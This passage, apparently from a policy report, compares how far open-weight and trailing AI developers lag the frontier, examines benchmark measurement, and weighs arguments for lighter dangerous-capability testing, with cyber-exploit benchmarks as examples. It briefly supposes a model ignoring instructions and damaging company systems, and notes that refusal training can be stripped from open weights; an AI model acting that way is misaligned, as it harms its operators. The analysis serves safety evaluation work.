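The table contains evidence for both a widening and a narrowing gap. Epoch's general estimate rose by a month, less than the two months that a different rule adds. AISI's cyber estimate fell by several months. This comparison is more reliable because AISI used only 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. But AISI measured the narrower gap against closed models released up to February 2026. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

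The rows also cover different sets of models. Epoch's general estimates track whichever open model is best on a given day, so most open models are further behind than those estimates indicate. CAISI's estimate covers only one developer, DeepSeek. Both estimates could be right, since DeepSeek could be eight months behind while the best open model was six months behind.

### Why the estimates disagree

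Estimates disagree most about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. DeepSeek estimated that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's reported benchmark results would place it even closer, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's own results placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old.

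Some of the difference comes from who chose the benchmarks. DeepSeek chose those in its report, whereas CAISI committed to a set in advance. CAISI's set included two benchmarks whose tasks are not public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A developer can train a model towards public tests, either deliberately or by collecting their questions with other text from the internet. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, so its own figures may understate the gap.

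CAISI's scores for some of the benchmarks, in per cent, show the pattern. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model.

| Benchmark | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
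| PortBench (software) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 79 | 63 | 46 | No score |

V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 or close to it on the public mathematics and science tests, but 16 or 17 points behind on the two private ones. Training towards public tests would produce this pattern, but the two software benchmarks suggest that something else contributes. V4 Pro is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 16 points behind on PortBench, which is private, yet it is only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini on both. Strong and weak models score much alike on SWE-Bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 8 points, compared with 37 on PortBench. Such a benchmark will make any trailing model look close to the frontier, even if its developer never trained for the test.

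#### Budgets, hosting and effort

An evaluator's results also depend on elicitation, meaning how well it draws out what a model can do. This depends partly on the token budget: *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and AISI's later tests showed that Opus 4.6 gets further in a simulated attack with more tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of research on hacking tasks, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete, half the time, tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran the failed tasks with 10 million tokens, this rose to 10.5 hours. The summary also reports that the leading models' figure has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and at that rate the increase equals about ten months of progress. Some of the gain probably came from having another try. Even so, an evaluator that gave one model a larger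 budget than another could create or erase any lag in the table of estimates.

CAISI and AISI both avoided this by giving the models equal budgets of tokens, but the price of those tokens varies widely between models. A run of 100 million tokens in one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. If repeated attempts help, the practical gap is smaller than the gap at equal tokens. AISI also made no special effort to optimise the open models, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

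A poor installation can lower an open-weight model's scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked its installation by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. A technical fault is therefore unlikely to explain the eight-month lag.

#### Models that leaders hold back

All these estimates compare followers with models that evaluators could test, and Epoch notes that leading laboratories don't always release their best models. For example, in June 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on its Intelligence Index, but the model was unavailable at the time. The best available model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56, and the best open-weight models scored 44. The open-weight models were therefore 12 points behind the best available model and 16 behind Claude Fable 5. A developer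 may also have stronger models that no outsider has tested, which would widen the gap by an unknown amount.

Counting only released models is the practical choice, because analysts would have to guess at the capabilities of unreleased ones. But leading developers test their models before release, and they have the most reason to when a model is more capable than any the public can use. An analyst who uses the public frontier to explain this testing is using a measure of capability that is several months out of date.

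### General and domain-specific distance

A developer can be close to the frontier in one domain and far from it in another. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on three public mathematics tests. But it solved an estimated 32 per cent of CAISI's benchmark of hacking challenges, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, while Opus 4.6 solved 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. Open models also trailed by more than the general average on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, where Epoch found them about seven months behind in September 2026.

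Distances can differ within a domain too. AISI's short cyber tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. At all four difficulty levels of these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

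AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks but many short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. This matters for other risks because poor long-range planning would limit a model in any dangerous activity that requires sustained independent work, while a missing hacking skill would limit it only in cyberattacks.

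The simulated network results also show a weakness of measuring the gap in time. A time gap gives the age of the level a follower has reached, but leaves out how far the leaders have moved since. GLM-5.2 trailed by seven months, but Mythos Preview was already averaging 22 steps when GLM-5.2 came out. When the frontier advances in jumps, a follower can be a few months behind and still lack the capability that concerns evaluators most. CAISI later concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

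Comparisons of catastrophic-risk testing should use each developer's distance from the frontier in the domain being tested. A developer six months behind on cyberattacks has that much less reason to test for them, however capable its model is at mathematics. The lag estimates above cover general ability and cyber, but not biological weapons or loss of control, and AISI cautions against inferring other capabilities from its cyber results. An analyst comparing biological testing therefore has to use a general index, and should expect it to misstate how far behind some developers are in biology.

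### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a moving index

The measured distance between Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier changed considerably within weeks. Artificial Analysis describes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of benchmark results in four categories. Such an average falls if a benchmark becomes harder. Under item response theory, which the ECI uses, the lower results would instead be treated as a sign of harder tasks, and the estimates of ability would stay roughly the same.

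Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, had already gone through such a change. On the day of its release, it scored 54 and the three leading models scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). Ten days later the gap had grown to 6 points because GPT-5.5 had been released with a score of 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, Artificial Analysis revised its index, and K2.6's score dropped to 43.

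In October 2026 K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, and the gap grew to 12 points, with K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-November, and it led the index with 65. If K3.1 Pro still scored 46, it was then 19 points behind.

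| Date in 2026 | Moonshot model | Its score | Best available model | Score gap | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 57 | 3 | First result |
| 30 April | Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 60 | 6 | New leading model |
| 16 June | Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 56 | 13 | New method and new leading model |
| 27 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 58 | 12 | New method |
| Mid-November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 65 | 19 | New leading model |

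Moonshot's K3.1 Pro fell 16 points further behind the leader in the autumn. Seven of those points came from new leading models and reflect a real change in its position. The other 9 came from the index's new method and probably don't reflect a sudden change. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 per cent of the index, so K3.1 Pro may have lost an advantage on public tests that had made it look closer to the leader than it was. Artificial Analysis also added two benchmarks, upgraded three and dropped three others, so the index may now include tasks at which K3.1 Pro was always weaker.

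The gap looks small when measured by users' preferences. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives K3.1 Pro 1,482 points for 16 to 22 November and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527. On the standard scale for such ratings, a difference of 45 points means that voters would prefer K3.1 Pro about 44 per cent of the time. Yet K3.1 Pro was also 21 points below Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. A small gap in score can coincide with a long gap in time because Arena ratings barely reflect recent progress. Opus 4.6 had the same rating as the new Fable 5.2. Voters' preferences for everyday answers are also a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. In the ranking for building web pages, a more demanding task, K3.1 Pro was 141 points behind the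 leader.

Such movements can change the estimated effect of ties, because an error in measuring distance undoes part of the adjustment for it. In the invented example of ten developers, strong ties added one point to a developer's testing score after adjustment for distance. If an index overstated the capability of one of the five trailing developers with weak ties and placed it near the frontier, the average score of the weakly tied developers there would fall from 7 to 5, and the adjusted effect of ties would double to two points. The analyst would be attributing to weak ties a low score that came from a weak model.

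### An open model's lag and a developer's lag

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the confounder is each developer's distance from the frontier, and the two gaps can differ widely. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scores 140.8 on the ECI. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, so its open model was more than nine points behind even though OpenAI led the field. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scores 149.1, and the open Kimi K2.6, released three weeks later, scores 151.6. Whether a model is open is therefore weak evidence of how far its developer is from the frontier, and not reliable evidence of the developer's ties to the safety community.

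It is better to calculate both gaps for each developer's best released model, which Epoch's May 2026 table allows for several companies on a single scale.

| Developer | Model | Release | ECI | Score gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 (closed) | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | 3.6 points | 3.6 months |
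| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 (open) | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 7.8 points | 8 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark (closed) | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 2.6 points | 2 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (open) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 6.1 points | 5 months |

xAI and Meta have weaker ties to the safety community than Anthropic, and both have stood near the frontier. Grok 4 scored 147.4, against 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, the strongest of its earlier rivals. In Epoch's edition of October 2025 it had 145.8 and was just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 146.1, so the order at the top depends on the edition, but xAI was level with the leaders in both. Four weeks after Grok 4, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, which scores 144.7. At that point, on this index, the developer with strong ties was the one behind.

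A developer's distance from the frontier can also change quickly. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that was 7 points behind the best model in the October 2025 edition. A year after that release, Meta's Muse Spark was less than 3 points behind. The two editions use slightly different scores, but the difference is too small to account for Meta's progress. A single distance for Meta would be wrong for at least one of these models, so a study of testing needs a separate distance for each release.

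By July 2026 the order had changed again. Artificial Analysis reported in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) that six laboratories had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index, up from two in early June. Scores included 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 57 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 56 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 54 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 51 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Moonshot was at that point ahead of two closed American developers, xAI and Meta, and of every Anthropic model then on general sale except Fable 5. The later revision of the index is a reason for caution, because K3 might have lost ground on private tests, as its successor apparently did.

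Different developers' models do sometimes score about the same, at least on public measures of general ability, so their testing can be compared at similar capability. The closest match in Epoch's table is from 8 April 2026, when Meta's Muse Spark had 155.1 points and Anthropic's best generally available model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 155.3. But Anthropic also had Mythos Preview that month, with restricted access, so Meta was probably much further behind Anthropic's strongest model than behind Opus 4.6.

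## Whether a developer below the risk thresholds may test less

A trailing developer can argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous and that full testing would waste money. If the argument is sound, a careful developer with strong ties to the safety community would also test less in the same position, so light testing by a trailing developer with weak ties would be poor evidence about how such ties affect testing. If the argument holds only under conditions that the developer hasn't met, distance from the frontier doesn't justify the missing tests, though it could still be why the developer skipped them.

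### The threshold argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm that a model could help cause rises with its capability.
2. Below a risk threshold, the added danger is small.
3. Cheap tests can show that a model is below the threshold.
4. Full testing is costly.
5. Therefore, a developer whose cheap tests place its model below the threshold may skip the full tests.

The easiest premise to document is that testing takes substantial staff time and computing power. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, treats at least 20 working days as an appropriate time to prepare, run and analyse most evaluations. It also calls for evaluators with qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience, and for enough computing power for long and repeated runs. A small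 company would have to take such evaluators away from other work, which might include security or safety research.

A developer that has run the cheap tests can treat the remaining ones as an investment. They are worth their cost C if

p × d × L > C

where p is the probability that the model is above the threshold even though the cheap tests placed it below, d is the probability that full testing would reveal this and lead the developer to prevent the harm, and L is the expected loss if nobody prevents it. Suppose, with invented figures, that full testing costs $2 million, d is one half and L is $1 billion. Full testing is then worthwhile whenever p is above 0.4 per cent.

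Distance from the threshold matters because it lowers the probability, before testing, that a model is above it. Suppose the cheap tests flag 95 per cent of the models that are above the threshold and wrongly flag 10 per cent of those below it. If 10 in every 100 comparable models are above the threshold, the tests miss an average of 0.5 of those 10 and clear 81 of the other 90. A model that passes then has a 0.6 per cent chance of being above the threshold (0.5 ÷ 81.5), so full testing is still worthwhile. If only 1 in 100 is above the threshold, the chance falls to about 0.06 per cent, and the developer can reasonably stop. The same cheap tests can therefore be enough for a developer far behind the frontier but not for one close to it.

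This calculation counts everybody's losses. A company pays for its own tests, but most victims of an attack would be people outside it, so a company that considers only its own losses will stop testing too soon. Staff and advisers who worry about catastrophic risk may insist on counting outsiders' losses too, which is one way ties could affect testing at any distance from the frontier.

### When stronger models are already available

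Another version of the argument rests on the marginal risk of a release, which is the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm without it. If criminals can already use a better model, releasing a weaker one adds little risk, even if the weaker one is above a risk threshold. In the invented example, reducing L to a tenth of its value raises the break-even probability from 0.4 to 4 per cent, so the developer can tolerate far more doubt about its cheap tests.

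Whether a developer may test less depends on what counts as already available. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has assessors consider how much a model adds to existing tools and information, including open-weight models. This comparison supports less testing for a closed model that is weaker than the best open-weight one, but not for the strongest open-weight model, because there is no better one to compare it with. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

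Z.ai could reply that several closed models were stronger, but closed models come with monitoring and access controls that open-weight models lack. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the parameters can often reverse this training easily. Some attackers wouldn't need to reverse it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most overtly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building attacks on software flaws. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison. A model four months behind the frontier may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a frontier model that refuses harmful requests.

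A release can also add to marginal risk by making an existing capability cheaper, even if it is no more capable than earlier models. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Small additions also accumulate. Suppose each new open-weight model completes one more step of a 32-step attack than the previous one. Every developer can truthfully call its release a minor change, yet 20 such releases could take attackers from a failed attempt to a successful one. Two developers with equally strong models can also each correctly say that their own adds nothing because the other's exists, which leaves neither with a reason to find out what the models can do.

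The marginal version of the argument is weakest for loss of control. If a model running inside a company ignores its instructions and damages the company's systems, a stronger model elsewhere doesn't reduce the damage. A developer can still argue that its model isn't capable enough to escape control, but that is the threshold argument, which needs evidence about the model itself.

### How policies and laws use the argument

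*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is the clearest defence of lighter testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote it as a template for developers substantially behind the leaders. Under the template, a developer can consider its model safe to release with respect to catastrophic risk if three conditions hold. The model must score below the early-2024 frontier on general benchmarks. It must score substantially below the frontier models of that time, and below human experts, on cheap tests related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The developer must also not have specially trained the model on biological or chemical data.

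If the model fails any of these conditions, full testing begins. METR leaves the limits blank for the developer to fill in but supplies reference scores. On BioLP-Bench, a test of laboratory knowledge, the average expert scored 38 per cent, OpenAI's o1 scored 33 per cent and GPT-4o scored 20 per cent, so a cautious developer might set its limit at 15 per cent. Under the template, the developer also commits to forecasting how much computing power a future model would need to cross the limits, and to consulting an outside auditor every three to six months.

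Microsoft also tests in two stages. It first runs benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use, which it treats as leading indicators of dangerous abilities. It runs them during and after a model's initial training, after later training, before release, and at least every six months after that. Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment, in which evaluators may retrain it or connect it to tools to find out the most it can do. They then rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft justifies the first stage by saying that it builds many models for speed and efficiency, and that these models don't need the same scrutiny.

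The European code allows a developer to do less for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, the model must score at most slightly higher than a safe reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the particular danger. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must leave a safety margin for measurement error. The developer can then skip independent outside evaluation of that danger, and in some cases needn't publish a summary of its report or update the report every six months.

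These conditions limit the exemption's usefulness to a trailing developer. The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment with acceptable results, though one released before the European Commission published the chapter can also qualify. The developer must also know the reference model well. The Commission assumes this for the developer's own models, but for anyone else's it requires access to everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters. Z.ai, for example, could not use a stronger closed model from OpenAI as its reference without that access. The exemption therefore mainly helps companies that have already tested a stronger model of their own. The usual requirement for a full assessment of the reference model should also prevent a developer from building a chain of exempt models, each slightly stronger than the last.

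The code spells out duties under the EU AI Act, which applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the Commission can change.

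| Rule | What brings fuller duties | Type of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's template | Reaching a general or danger-specific score set below the early-2024 frontier, or special training on biological or chemical data | Fixed |
| Microsoft, deeper assessment | Showing frontier capabilities on general benchmarks | Relative to the frontier |
| Microsoft, extra safeguards | A high or critical rating for a particular danger | Fixed |
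| European code, outside evaluation | Exceeding a safe reference model by more than a minor amount | Fixed by the chosen reference model |
| AI Act, definition | Matching the most advanced models | Relative to the frontier |
| AI Act, presumption | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Fixed until the Commission changes it |

Microsoft does not give a number for frontier capabilities, but the bar for its first stage rises as the best models improve, because it uses only benchmarks on which those models typically score below 70 per cent. GPQA-Diamond, the science test on which GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent, would no longer qualify. The later risk ratings, by contrast, depend on what a model can do. For autonomy, a model is rated low if it can complete only a few basic tasks, such as programming work that takes a person less than an hour, and high if it can complete a range of tasks that take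 a person several days.

### Why the type of threshold matters

A developer that stays a constant distance behind the leader will eventually have to test fully under a fixed threshold, but may never have to under a relative one. Suppose the leading model scores 100 in January, the top score rises by 10 points a month, and a follower is always four months behind. If danger begins at 130, a fixed threshold at that score requires full testing from the leader in April and from the follower in August. A relative threshold that covers only models within 20 points of the leader never applies to the follower, which is always 40 points behind. The follower's model is still exempt in December, when it scores 170.

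Relative thresholds suit some purposes. The leader has the most to discover, because there are no earlier results or incidents from equally capable models to learn from. A relative threshold also fits the marginal-risk argument, provided that people can misuse the stronger models. But neither reason shows that a follower's model is harmless. If a computer network couldn't survive an attack by the best model in February, it probably can't survive one by a follower's equally capable model in June, unless somebody has improved its defences in between.

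The experts who led the drafting of the European code prefer a threshold that moves with the frontier. In a statement published with the chapter, they say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, and warn that the limit of 10²⁵ operations could soon cover hundreds of models. They urge the Commission to concentrate on risks specific to the frontier. Their worry about the burden is reasonable, since training compute is only a rough guide to danger. But restricting the rules to the newest capabilities would exempt later developers from duties that the leaders had when they reached the same level.

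A fixed capability threshold avoids this problem as long as developers set it at a dangerous level. If they set it much lower, it soon stops separating weak models from strong ones. METR's example threshold, the early-2024 frontier, would almost certainly exclude GLM-5.2 from lighter testing, because CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The strongest Chinese followers are behind the current leaders but far above the level at which METR's template allows lighter testing. METR expects developers to revise their thresholds, and raising them could be defensible if later testing showed that models above the old thresholds were safe.

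### Showing that a model is below a threshold

The argument depends on quick initial tests, so it never justifies testing nothing. Developers usually publish general benchmark results when they release a model, and under Microsoft's procedure such results would count as the first stage. A developer that publishes them therefore has some evidence about its model's danger, even if it has run no dedicated risk tests. The strength of that evidence depends on the margin. A model that struggles with simple programs probably can't take over a company's network, but one that writes software about as well as the leading models might be able to.

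General scores are less reliable for comparing models close to a threshold. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other in CAISI's tests of rewriting programs, fixing software and answering science questions, but GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, against an estimated 32 per cent for V4 Pro. That difference is weak evidence by itself because the uncertainty is large. However, AISI also found GLM-5.2 stronger on its short cyber tasks, where V4 Pro matched only the older Claude Opus 4.5.

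The problem affects regulators too. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for European policymakers, proposes identifying high-impact capabilities from a varied set of existing benchmarks. It uses principal components analysis, which reduces many related scores to a few numbers that preserve most of the variation between models. This is a sensible way to measure general ability, but a model trained intensively on computer security or biology could have an ordinary general score and an unusual ability to cause harm. That is why METR's template and the European code also require tests for particular dangers. Microsoft plans to move its first stage toward such tests as they improve.

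Careless testing can also produce a low score. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics benchmarks and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. An error of that size wouldn't matter for a developer far below a threshold, but it could make a model just above the threshold appear to be below it. Later improvements in tools and prompts can also raise performance. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict it if a later test puts it above the threshold, so it needs a wider margin below the threshold from the start.

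Some dangers have no threshold yet. Microsoft's framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation of people, but the company is still researching how to test for loss of control and what level of risk to accept, and it describes its work on manipulation in similar terms. A low general score makes both dangers less likely, but it can't show that a model has passed a test that hasn't been defined. The threshold argument is therefore a stronger reason to test less for cyberattacks than to test less for loss of control.

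### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GLM-5.2

If followers improve as fast as leaders, they reach a fixed threshold later by the length of their lag. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the first launch it treated as High in cyber capability under its own safety framework. It did this as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. AISI later estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber, so a follower would reach the same capability between early June and early September.

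Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 131 days after GPT-5.3-Codex. The two models performed comparably on AISI's short tasks, which allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2's closest matches among the closed models stayed the same when AISI used more tasks and 50 million tokens per task. CAISI's separate tests put GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities near those of Opus 4.6, another model from February. Because the two institutes used different tasks, their similar findings are less likely to reflect a lucky result on one set.

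CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old and which OpenAI had not treated as High in cyber. A developer that used only this comparison to decide what to test would have concluded that its model was below the level at which OpenAI became cautious. In the cyber comparison, however, GLM-5.2 was about equal to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Results on full attacks cast doubt on that equivalence. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as November's Opus 4.5. Only 8 of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so they provide limited evidence about the hardest work. CAISI tested how well models could turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available points, against 38 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. If the relevant danger is a model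 that can carry out an entire attack unaided, GLM-5.2 may still have been below the threshold.

OpenAI's precautionary rule applied to this kind of uncertainty. A developer that followed the same rule would have needed evidence to rule out the High level before release. Z.ai published results on programming benchmarks, but CAISI records that it reported no results of its own for the model's cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards against misuse. Z.ai may have run risk tests privately, but it gave outsiders no direct evidence that it had checked the model's cyber capabilities.

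GLM-5.2's programming results make the omission harder to defend. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding capability when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software benchmark. But if Z.ai believed its own estimate, it had reason to think the model was close to the frontier in a skill closely related to hacking, so it couldn't justify light testing by saying the model was far behind. If Z.ai had a lower private estimate, publishing the cyber tests that supported it would have strengthened its case.

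The government results came too late to affect the release, because by then Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai made the parameters available, and published it on 17 July.

Z.ai could have done all this without a precise forecast. Once OpenAI had treated a model as High in February, any developer that expected to trail by a few months could have begun preparing cyber tests. The European Commission's code includes such preparation through estimates of when developers will reach the next level of risk, and METR's template calls for similar forecasts. A trailing developer often has better information for these forecasts than the leader had, because it can see what level the leader has reached and when.

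### The case for lighter testing

A favourable result later doesn't show that a developer's decision to skip a test was reasonable when the developer made it. GLM-5.2 did turn out to be much weaker than the strongest closed models, and a defender of Z.ai could argue that full testing would have been expensive and only confirmed what was expected. But Z.ai needed the evidence before making an irreversible release, and much of what outsiders know about the model's cyber capabilities comes from tests that governments completed afterwards.

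A capability can also become less dangerous over time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. If they use those months to find and repair flaws, a capability that justified caution in February may do less damage in June. Leaders and followers could then reasonably have different thresholds, even for identical models. This is a good reason to move a threshold when there is evidence of better defences, but not to move it automatically whenever a stronger model appears. The argument applies poorly to biological weapons, because a few months of preparation would probably achieve little against them.

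The scarcity of expertise is a stronger reason to let these developers test less. The European code excuses developers from outside evaluation if they search early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and can't find one. This exception suggests that the drafters expected qualified evaluators to be hard to find. If every trailing developer hired evaluators for a complete assessment, the evaluators would have less time for the models most likely to be dangerous. The code also calls for testing proportionate to the risk and allows simpler procedures for small companies. A fair standard for a developer well below every threshold might therefore leave out long outside evaluations and trials with human participants.

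METR's template answers several of the objections by adding tests that take less work than full ones. A developer that tests biological, cyber and AI-research abilities separately is less likely to miss a domain in which its model is strong. Setting limits well below the dangerous level allows for errors, and regular forecasts give warning before a new model crosses those limits. METR also accepts that a developer can sometimes show that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that others have already tested. This comparison is much more convincing when the developer's model is clearly weaker than the tested one than when the two are close.

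Some tests are cheap, so trailing developers can't easily cite cost as a reason to skip them. METR suggests Cybench, a public collection of hacking tasks released in 2024, as one possible first test. The computing for ten attempts by GLM-5.2 at a simulated attack as long as AISI's would cost roughly $460 at the prices AISI used, not counting the labor to set up the simulation and examine the results. That is a small expense for Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI.

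Being far below the risk thresholds can therefore justify skipping some tests much better than others. It is a good reason to postpone a human trial, but none of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had run one on its flagship model, so postponed trials can't explain much of the difference in testing between them. It is a much weaker reason to omit an inexpensive test of cyberattack capabilities, especially before releasing open weights. If a trailing developer tested lightly because of this distance, one would expect it to publish results from inexpensive tests showing how far below the threshold its model is, and to say in advance what score would lead it to test more. Z.ai had no published safety framework in which to make that commitment.

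## What followers take over from leaders

Z.ai published no cyber benchmark results of its own with GLM-5.2, but it included three cyber benchmarks in the model card for its successor, GLM-5.3. Outside researchers built all three, and leading American laboratories were using them before the card appeared. A trailing developer can take over tests, test results and perhaps abilities from the leaders, so how much it tests depends partly on the leaders. This complicates the comparison between developers with strong and weak ties to the safety community, because the leaders may have influenced the companies that analysts compare them with.

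### Where Z.ai's cyber tests came from

The oldest of the three is *CyberGym*. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), all at UC Berkeley, built it from 1,507 known security flaws in 188 software projects. A model reads a description of a flaw and the program's source code, then has to write an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. At first, the best models succeeded on only about 20 per cent of the tasks. Anthropic was using the benchmark by October 2025, when its *Building AI for cyber defenders* gave results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues list Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM alongside Claude as models whose developers have adopted the test. The GLM report they cite seems to be the one on GLM-5, from early 2026, so Z.ai probably knew the benchmark months before it released GLM-5.2.

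*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) begins roughly where CyberGym stops. The model receives an input that triggers a flaw and must build a working attack. To succeed, it must read a secret value that it can reach only by running code without permission, and a second AI agent checks that the attack used the intended flaw. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Academics at four institutions designed the benchmark, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. The first results, from May 2026, already included Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which solved 4 tasks, while Claude Mythos Preview solved 157.

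The third benchmark, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 flaws in V8 and divides the route from reaching the faulty code to controlling the program into 16 capabilities, each of which a computer can verify. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement.

Leading laboratories took up the two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, within weeks. Anthropic included a section on ExploitBench in a system card, its name for a model card, in May 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported results for both benchmarks on 26 June. Anthropic added ExploitGym in July, in the card for Claude Opus 5. Z.ai's card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), contains a result dated 14 August, so the card came out at least seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

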